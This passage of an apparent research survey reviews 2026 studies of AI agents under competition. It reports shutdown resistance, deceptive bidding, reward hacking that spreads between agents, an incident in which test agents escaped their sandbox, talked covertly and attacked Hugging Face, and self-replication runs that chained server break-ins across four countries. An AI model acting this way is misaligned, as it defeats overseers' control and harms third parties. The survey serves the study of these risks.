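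The approved report resembles utility indifference because it counted as completing the job, so the agent lost less by stopping. Fourteen of the 18 runs with this option ended in an accepted report. The samples are small, but the results suggest that designers can sometimes remove a reason for misbehaviour without retraining the model.

### Requests to stop during programming work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to turn almost any recording of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the recording at some point, add a request to stop, and see what a model does next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six different requests, ten stopping points, and 50 tasks or conversations from each of three collections. Two of these, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are standard collections of programming tasks, and the third,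 SWE-chat, contains developers' real conversations with a coding agent.

An agent shouldn't necessarily stop for anyone who tells it to, so the researchers let the models check whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. The models still failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of tests on any collection.

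A smaller experiment left out the signature check. In another, the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in the data that agents read while working. The agents were supposed to ignore these requests and carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
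| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 appeared to resist shutdown without the signature check but to comply fully with the check in place, so much of its apparent resistance may have been doubt about who sent the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the fake requests. A customer might reasonably prefer an agent that resists shutdown to one that any stray message can halt. A reliable signature check reduces this drawback of obedience, so it should weaken selection against agents that obey.

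Doubt doesn't explain every failure, since some came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up 61% of failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that the agents gave. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of failures involved suspicion of the request, mostly from Qwen, and 22% involved putting the task first. On SWE-bench, the agents gave no explanation for 52% of failures, which could reflect a habit of carrying on.

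Some apparent resistance was probably a mistake. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model accepted the request but chose the option to postpone stopping, without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. In another case, Kimi K3 received a budget warning that included an order to stop, and treated the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

Models stopped most reliably when they were told that the team had cancelled the task. This fits the reasoning explanation, because there is little point in finishing work that nobody will use. On SWE-bench, the rate of failing to stop also rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models wrote that they had nearly finished. But on Terminal-Bench the rate peaked in the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

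Models may behave better if they recognise that they are being tested. The researchers asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. SWE-chat transcripts with the shutdown request averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Transcripts from the two benchmarks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98, so the SWE-chat results are probably the best guide to behaviour in ordinary work.

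The failure rates are far below Palisade's, but this doesn't show that newer models are safer. Palisade's test gave models a chance to interfere with the shutdown itself, while this one recorded only their response to a request, so an agent that persuaded its operators never to make the request would get a perfect score. The test also covers only goals given in the models' instructions. A model that had acquired a goal of its own in training might have a stronger reason to resist.

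### Resistance as a side effect of training

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for trained habits. The researchers ran an automated search for sets of about 150 training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Resistance to shutdown was one of eight behaviours they looked for. The search used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found 6,575 such datasets. When they trained five other models on these datasets, 72% had the intended side effect in all five.

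Ye and colleagues then examined 64 of the datasets more closely, eight for each behaviour. Training on two-thirds of these made the small model more likely to express resistance to shutdown, although most of those datasets had come from searches for other behaviours. They suggest that the original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a refusal, and that further training made it more willing to engage with them. This would explain the change without a survival goal or a reward for resistance.

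Such side effects are also hard to foresee. Machine-learning researchers who read a dataset's examples correctly predicted one of its effects in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A company that trains an obedient model further on its own data might therefore weaken that obedience without noticing. However, the models tested were fairly small, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared in repeated training runs. The experiments also measured only single written replies, and a model that expresses resistance in conversation won't necessarily act on it.

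### Training models to be neutral about shutdown

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train the neutrality that Thornley proposed into language models as well as coin-collecting agents. In their method, an agent attempts the same task many times, with no memory of its earlier attempts, and earns less for repeatedly choosing the same running time:

reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (score / best possible score for that running time)

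Here *i* is the number of the attempt, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this running time, *k* is the number of running times available, and λ is 0.9. Suppose an agent with two options chose the long run in its first two attempts. On the third, a perfect score earns 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember what it chose, it can't deliberately alternate. Its best strategy is to choose a running time at random and then do as well as possible in that time.

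The April 2026 version of the paper reported a neutrality score of 0.96 for one language model that answered questions about a small grid world. Cullen and colleagues later found that their language-model results had depended partly on the order of the answer options. In October they reported experiments in which four larger models received the options in random order and reasoned before answering. On unfamiliar kinds of task, these models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward. The four models' usefulness scores stayed at 0.99 or higher, though Thorstad's objection that this measure hides a safety tax still applies.

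A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower-quality work in order to run longer. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where its work will score 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, where it will score 9. It can spend time raising the chance of the later shutdown to 75%, but this lowers both scores by 2. The expected score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises its expected score makes the trade. A neutral agent refuses, because its work gets worse whichever shutdown time occurs. The table shows how often the models made this trade, including on a second set of questions where they had less to gain.

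| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Ordinary training, small gain | Neutrality training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training helped every model, but on the main test all four still usually gave something up to avoid an early shutdown. The improvement probably isn't just from more random choices, which would move a model's rate towards 50% but couldn't take Qwen's from 71% to 45%. The trained models also still took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved their work for at least one shutdown time and worsened it for neither.

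This experiment comes the closest of all these to the chess robot's calculation. It involves no request to stop, so the models can't be confused about whether to obey one, and they usually choose the answer that maximises the expected score. But the questions give the probabilities and scores, so the test doesn't show whether a model would make this calculation during its own work. The choices are also hypothetical, with no real shutdown to avoid.

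Another agent-side remedy changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its trained weights. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tested this on a very small model that had to choose between stopping and continuing. In 96 new shutdown scenarios, the method changed the answer from continuing to stopping in only two, and in each of those for only one ordering of the options. It changed no decisions in the scenarios that didn't involve shutdown.

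### What these tests miss about competition

In all these experiments, the researchers decide which models to run, and a model gains no copies by resisting. The results show that models differ, which is one of Lewontin's conditions for selection, but not whether resistance would pass to a model's successors or help the model spread.

The failure rate can be the same despite this difference. Suppose a company tells 10,000 agents to stop, 1% carry on, and the company replaces the rest with copies of those still running. If all the agents are identical and the failures are random, about 1% of the new agents will also fail to stop next time, so resistance hasn't spread. But if the 100 agents that carried on are all a version that never stops, every new agent will be that version too, and none will stop next time.

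Rivals could also change the situations agents face. In the *Instrumental Choices* experiments, agents took forbidden shortcuts in 1.9% of runs when the approved procedure worked and 17.6% when it was blocked. If competition for shared computing power blocked approved procedures in half of all jobs, unchanged agents would take shortcuts about 10% of the time. The agents did not interact in these experiments, so the results can't show whether they would also learn to take shortcuts from one another.

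Even if models complied perfectly in these tests, selection could still favor systems that are hard to remove, like the embedded one in Hendrycks's example, because their owners may never ask them to shut down.

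## Experiments on competing and interacting groups of models

A group of AI agents can start to misbehave even if each agent behaves well on its own. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and 10 of them cheat on Monday and 50 on Friday. The cause may be selection, where the company replaced honest agents with copies of the cheating ones because those scored higher. If the company copied nothing, the honest agents may have seen the cheating agents' work and imitated it, or each may have worked out for itself that cheating would raise its score.

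These causes respond to different remedies. If the company stops rewarding cheating, agents that reason about rewards have a reason to stop immediately, but agents that inherited a habit of cheating may continue until the company retrains or replaces them. If the company deletes the cheating agents' work from shared files, imitators have nothing to copy, but the other agents still have their habit or their reason to cheat.

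| Cause | Why cheating spreads | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People or markets keep and copy the agents that cheat | Change which agents get copied, and retrain or remove those that already have the habit |
| Imitation | Agents copy cheats that they have seen | Keep cheats out of shared records, or train agents not to copy them |
| Reasoning under incentives | Each agent works out that cheating pays | Make cheating unprofitable, or change what the agents want |

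### Farms with written constitutions

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, built a small economy in which AI agents decide how much to give to people and how much to spend on their own growth. It has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A language model runs each farm by following a constitution, a short list of written rules that also serves as the farm's only memory. Each round has five steps:

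1. Each farm chooses between two kinds of seed, whose yields it has to learn from experience.
2. The program pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. If both agree to trade, they make beer, and if either refuses, they make none.
3. Each farm gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Each farm revises its constitution in light of the round. In a quarter of farms, the program also has the model write one rule from scratch, which may replace an old one.
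5. Forty farms close and new ones take their places. The more beer a farm has invested, the more likely it is to win each new farm, which inherits its constitution.

This meets Lewontin's conditions for selection. The trait under selection is a form of resource-seeking, since a farm that gives less to people can expand faster. People give nothing back, so the rewards that can sustain alignment in Lo and Zhao's model are missing, and only other farms can restrain one that gives people less.

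Chassang started each population with a single constitution and ran it ten times for 100 rounds each, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Simple altruists had a rule to give people at least half of their beer. Enforcers also refused to trade with partners that hadn't committed to giving at least 40%. Strict enforcers also refused partners that weren't equally selective about their own trades. Pragmatic enforcers, which he designed after seeing the first results, relaxed their rules when sharing became rare.

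| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruists | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Strict enforcers | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Simple altruism disappeared quickly. Strict enforcement kept farms sharing longer than ordinary enforcement, but sharing then fell more steeply. In the last 20 rounds, farms in these three groups gave away only about 6% of their beer. Strict enforcers also refused so many trades that people got hardly more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers.

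Few farms dropped their concern for people all at once. Many late constitutions still mentioned it, but the rule had become weaker or conditional, or notes about seeds and growth had replaced it.

The sharing rule disappeared partly because of random rewriting, not only because of selection. Each round, the program rewrites one of the ten rules in a quarter of farms' constitutions, so any particular rule has a 2.5% chance of disappearing per round. Only about 8% of farms would still have their original sharing rule after 100 rounds, even if sharing didn't put farms at a disadvantage. Chassang varied the starting constitution, the language model and the way the program picks a rule to rewrite, but investment always won farms, so the results don't show how much of the decline selection caused. Enforcers kept sharing for longer under the same rewriting, which suggests that refusing trades helped,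 though their extra rules also gave them more reminders to share.

### Why strict enforcement collapses

Chassang explains these results with a simpler mathematical model. Suppose every farm shares its beer and refuses to trade with farms that don't. A farm that shares but trades with anyone loses nothing, because nobody checks how selective it is. Once these unselective farms are common, selfish farms can trade with them and spread. Adding a rule against trading with unselective farms creates the same problem, since nobody checks whether farms follow it. He proves that no finite series of such rules is evolutionarily stable.

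Strict enforcers close this gap by refusing any partner that is less strict than they are, including about this rule itself. A population of them is evolutionarily stable, but only against small invasions. Each kind of farm then trades only with its own kind, so the average amounts they invest are:

strict enforcer: (1 − *s*) × (1 − *u*)

selfish farm: *u*

Here *s* is the share of beer that enforcers give to people, and *u* is the share of farms that are selfish. If enforcers give away half their beer and 20% of farms are selfish, an enforcer invests 0.4 and a selfish farm 0.2, so the enforcers recover. If 40% are selfish, an enforcer invests 0.3 and a selfish farm 0.4. The two investments are equal when a third of farms are selfish. Above that share, enforcers decline, and the decline speeds up because each enforcer that disappears leaves the others with fewer partners.

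Selfish farms therefore need only a third of the population to take over, while strict enforcers need two-thirds to win it back. In a population of ten farms with one replacement at a time, a single selfish newcomer takes over 2.6% of the time, while a single strict enforcer among selfish farms does so only 0.005% of the time. If mutations in both directions are equally common and very rare, the population is in the selfish state about 99.8% of the time in the long run. Chassang considers equal mutation rates optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a rule than to rediscover it.

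However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. With 100 farms, the same formula puts a single selfish newcomer's chance of success at about four in a billion billion. Strict enforcement collapsed within 100 rounds in the simulation because many farms changed at once. Chassang chose high rates of rewriting and replacement to save time and money. Agents that rewrote their rules less often could sustain strict enforcement for much longer, so Bostrom's option of preventing mutation is more useful here than it first appeared.

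### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Strict enforcers do badly when they are a minority because they give away beer and refuse to trade with most potential partners. Pragmatic enforcers avoid both problems. In the mathematical version, they share nothing and trade with anyone while they make up less than half the population. Above half, they trade only with one another. They start sharing once their group is large enough to sustain it, which is above two-thirds of the population if they eventually give away half their beer.

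Such farms never grow more slowly than selfish ones. Chassang proves that, if mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, in the long run the population spends at least half its time entirely in the pragmatic state, where people get their full share.

The version in the simulation was less extreme. Pragmatic farms gave 50% of their beer when their trading partner had committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. When farms had given people less than 40% on average in the previous round, the pragmatic farms traded with any partner that gave something. People received about 25% more beer from pragmatic farms than from strict enforcers (p ≈ 0.05), but sharing still declined over time.

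Another model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking. Its pragmatic farms gave away 34% of their beer and its simple altruists 17%. Pragmatic farms also came first in two single runs with gpt-5-mini, but strict enforcers did slightly worse than ordinary ones in one of them.

This kind of flexibility would be dangerous in an agent that is meant to accept shutdown. If it accepted shutdown only while most other agents did, it would resist when resistance was already widespread and people most needed to be able to shut it down. A safer design would always accept shutdown and be flexible only about which agents it works with. It would still bear any safety tax while in a minority, so the size of the tax matters. If restraint reduced strict enforcers' growth by 2% instead of 50%, they would keep their advantage until selfish agents made up 49.5% of the population, rather than 33%.

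Enforcement also requires that farms can see one another's constitutions and that the constitutions accurately describe how farms behave. In the simulation they usually do, because the language model reads the constitution to decide what to do. Outside the simulation, an agent could publish one set of rules and follow another. Among strict enforcers that gave away half of their beer, an impostor that gave nothing would find just as many partners as they do and win new farms at twice their rate.

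Chassang acknowledges this problem. Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, for example, but outsiders would struggle to check that Claude applies it to every decision, and checking might expose trade secrets. Agents could judge one another by past choices instead, but Ely and Szentes's model suggests that even small errors in these judgments can let selfish types spread. Enforcement also requires agents to need one another. If a single system could grow both barley and hops, other agents' refusal to trade wouldn't hurt it.

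These constitutions combine both kinds of remedy. Each one changes how a single agent chooses, and its trading rules also change the competition every other agent faces. They address selection without requiring a world government, provided enough agents start with the right rules.

### Training on messages that win

Competition can also select among the outputs of a single model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated audience members chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

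After the second kind of training, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their earlier versions. Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The table shows how often another AI model judged the messages harmful.

| Type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
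| False campaign claims | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, some only slightly. Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 in 1,024, while Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of a short biography, misleading pitches and populism still increased on average, but false campaign claims didn't, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

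This is selection, although nobody copies a whole agent. The models produce varied messages, and training passes the traits of the winning ones to the next version. A model can come to make false claims this way without working out that they would sell more. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Cowen expected AI systems to evolve to please people, as these models did, but false claims can also please customers.

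One remedy is for the developer to discard winning messages that contain false claims before training on them, although this would work only as well as the developer's tests for falsehood. The company that provides the model can also refuse to train it. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data under its safety rules, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

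### Agents that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy when agents compete. They gave six models 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's business. Each bidder had information about its own abilities, costs and limits, but the client saw only what the bidders said. A separate AI model with access to the true information counted the false claims. After a session, an agent read the record, considered what had gone wrong and rewrote its own instructions once.

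Before this revision, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, even though their instructions didn't mention deception. Afterwards the range was 90% to 98%. The share of turns containing false claims rose more. For GPT-5, it went from 64% to 78%, while the model's win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The other five models changed in the same direction.

No agent in this experiment left more copies than another. Ying and colleagues also didn't test evolutionary stability, which would mean checking whether a few honest newcomers could displace a population of deceivers. Their result fits reasoning under incentives better than selection. When the agents revised their instructions without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes showed an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen3-Max's did in 60%.

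Ying and colleagues told some agents to revise towards honesty instead. Gemini then won every bid, and only about 40% of its turns contained false claims, compared with 82% after an unguided revision. But the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.7 to more than 5. They describe this as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The guided agent seems to have made more false claims in fewer turns, so the instruction may have changed the pattern of deception more than the amount.

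Strategies that agents developed in one scenario also worked in nine others. Agents that had revised their strategies towards deception did best. Gemini and Qwen won all nine scenarios this way, while Qwen won only six after revising towards honesty. These results may depend as much on the client as on deception, because the client could not check claims in any scenario.

If the client checked bids, agents would have less to gain from dishonesty. Suppose an honest bid wins 40% of the time and a dishonest one 60%. If the client catches and rejects a third of dishonest bidders, dishonest bids also win only 40% of the time, so an agent gains nothing from dishonesty. Asking the agents whether they had been deceptive would be less reliable. After revising towards deception, Gemini and Qwen failed to recognise about 30% of their own deception when they assessed it.

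### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among agents when nobody copies or retrains them. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

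When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, and the record marked any program that passed the test as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single example raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

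The 44% rate without any example is high because the instructions in that experiment said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Many agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, despite the explicit rule. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

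Two-thirds of the agents copied a cheat that had led to a penalty, although an agent that cared only about its score would have had little reason to do so. The example also showed them how to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record went on to cheat.

The habit of cheating persisted mainly when agents stayed in the same conversation. In that case, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

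Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without any labels. One agent always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest work. On the first problem, cheating spread to 11% of the other agents in the first round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

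Because the models' weights stayed the same, the remedy is to control what agents see and when. If honest agents in the networks warned the others that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. In teams that received a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with only 20% if it hadn't. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but hasn't yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats stops the spread.

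Choosing a different model might also help, although rankings vary between tests. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Selection could turn this temporary imitation into a lasting trait. Suppose a company ran gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on these problems and kept only the agents that passed the faulty test. It would drop every copy of Opus, leaving only agents that readily copy cheats. Hidden tests would also help here, because they would stop the company from rewarding agents that cheat.

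### Ideas and agents in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Cotra (2026), one of the independent investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how to fool the program that would score them, rather than to get the answers to their tasks, which they could already work out by cheating.

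Chassang asks how well this event fits his farming game. The official reports don't suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself, so agents weren't multiplying as the farms do. He argues that ideas were multiplying instead, like Richard Dawkins's memes, pieces of culture that spread from mind to mind. When agents imitate each other, selection can act on the ideas, because some messages gain more followers than others.

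One agent incorrectly told others that the scoring program would check how they had found an answer, as well as whether it was right, and later agents accepted this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the program made no such check. Many agents kept working on the attack for days after they had the right answer, without improving their scores. The claim spread even though it didn't help the agents that believed it.

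The agents' behavior also separates resource-seeking from self-preservation. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. Their written reasoning suggests that at least some of this resource-seeking was deliberate. But Cotra found that several agents ended their own runs early so that the others could learn from the result. An agent that reasoned like the chess robot, and cared only about its own task, wouldn't do that. Stopping one agent does little to keep a shared idea from spreading, though, as long as the messages remain for others to read.

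Selection had probably acted earlier, during training. OpenAI found that attempts to get around the training environment's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an agent that copied the program it was supposed to recreate and earned a reward for completing the task. Brennan and colleagues caution that the agents' conduct during the intrusion doesn't establish how they came to behave that way. Some agents also refused to take part, so training had not made them all behave the same way.

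The agents also had a reason to look for another way to succeed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. Blocked procedures had a similar effect in the *Instrumental Choices* experiments.

Before the attack, OpenAI unintentionally tried one of the remedies for imitation when repairs to its systems in early July erased an earlier message board. Agents set up a new one within days. Deleting the messages removed the ideas but not the agents' readiness to communicate, which OpenAI thinks came from training other agents to work in teams. To prevent a repeat, developers may have to stop rewarding such behaviour in training and retrain the models that have already learned it. They could also give agents an accepted way to report that a task is impossible, which reduced shortcuts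 in the *Instrumental Choices* experiments.

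## Replication limits, company rules and agreements in practice

The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't appear to have copied themselves. But some models can now do so in laboratory tests, and few rules forbid it. AI companies have written rules about shutdown for their own models, and in 2026 several companies began discussing slowing down together.

### Tests of self-copying

To copy itself, a language-model agent first needs access to a computer powerful enough to run it. It then has to transfer its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and install the software that lets it run and take actions.

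Pan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some AI systems could already replicate themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describe a later test by Pan's group in which the model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts. But Pan's group had given the model access to the target computer, so it did not have to break in.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black and colleagues, measures separate skills, such as obtaining computing power, stealing weights and staying installed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. Passing meant at least one success in ten tries, which is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries would pass 52% of the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

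*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats Pan's results as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study had models find resources, avoid detection and keep spreading without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that loss of control would require a combination of abilities that AI systems did not yet have.

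In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined more of the steps in one test. They told an agent to break into a server, steal its login details and install a working copy of a model there. The agent worked without human help, and a run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

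| Model | Runs refused | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

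Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The targets were easy, though, because each server had one simple security flaw and no other defences. Refusals also greatly affected some models' results, but they offer less protection with the two Qwen models, because anyone can download the weights and train the models to stop refusing.

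Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same on a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Whether such copies would multiply depends on how often they succeed and how quickly people remove them:

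new copies per copy = attempts × success rate × share that survive long enough to copy again

The population grows if this number is above 1. With a success rate of one in three and nobody removing copies, each copy has to make more than three attempts for the population to grow. If each copy makes ten attempts, defenders have to remove at least 70% of the new copies before they copy themselves to stop the growth. The success rate would probably be much lower outside the laboratory, since most servers are better defended and lack the specialised chips that these models need.

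*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates a model's ability to replicate by combining its success rates on separate steps, such as finding its own files and copying them to another machine. This takes less work than a full test but could miss failures between steps. When Qwen3.5-122B didn't refuse, it gained full control of the server in 64% of runs. It then had to start a second agent to do the copying, and that agent found the model's files in only 26% of runs. The success rate fell most at the handover between the two agents.

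Air and colleagues told the agents to copy themselves, so their results show what models can do, not what they are inclined to do. They cite two earlier studies of inclination. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate while running a computer service under pressure. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

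*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of a service that the agent has to maintain. An agent that copies itself here may do so only because copying helps with the job, just as the chess robot guards its plug to win games.

### What a ban on self-copying would change

Scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed at a 2024 meeting in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *AI Deception* (2025) also describes self-replication as a red-line risk. Neither has legal force. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act mentions self-replicating models as a risk for developers to consider, but the act does not ban them. Laws against hacking generally cover a person who sends out an agent to break into servers, but they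 would not obviously cover an agent that rents a server and installs itself there.

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their own rules on replication over a period when measured ability rose sharply. Each company has a safety framework that sets out which model abilities require extra safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's framework originally required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 Anthropic reduced this ability to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them, and in 2026 it removed replication from the list of abilities that trigger those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities that can hold up a release to a category for further research.

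A ban on self-copying addresses one of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, unequal copying, and only in part. It would stop an agent from spreading by copying itself, but developers and customers could still copy the systems they prefer. Agents would also still vary, and successors would still inherit traits. In Hendrycks's example of the embedded system, the trait spreads even though companies do all the copying.

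A ban would therefore keep people in the position of breeders, as Müller and colleagues recommend, but it wouldn't determine which systems they copy. It would still be quite valuable, because people can change their minds about which systems to copy, and they can turn off a system more easily when it hasn't spread to computers they don't know about. Removing unequal copying altogether would require fixing the number of copies of every system regardless of how useful it was, which developers and customers are unlikely to accept.

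A ban on replication would be hard to enforce for models that are already public. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. Guarding the weights can't prevent that, so a ban would also have to cover the computers that run the copies.

A reasoning agent can seek resources without copying itself. It could take computing credits from another team, as some agents did in the *Instrumental Choices* experiments, or earn money and rent more servers for its existing copy. A ban on copying could also give such an agent a stronger reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the chess robot would win its remaining 1,000 games, and a backup would win 900 of them if someone unplugged it. With a one-in-five chance of being unplugged, the robot would give up at most 0.2 × 100 = 20 games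 to guard its plug. Without the backup, it would give up as many as 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The ban still helps people, because unplugging a robot with no backup stops it completely.

### Company rules on shutdown

Companies have also written rules for how their models should respond when people want to stop them. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has promised superintelligent systems that are subordinate and controllable, according to dig.watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than get around a rule to complete it. Microsoft had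 not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version from 2027.

Following the rule about failing means completing fewer jobs, which customers would notice. GLM-5.1 broke a rule to complete one of the *Instrumental Choices* jobs, which GPT-5.5 left unfinished. A customer who looked only at finished jobs would prefer GLM-5.1.

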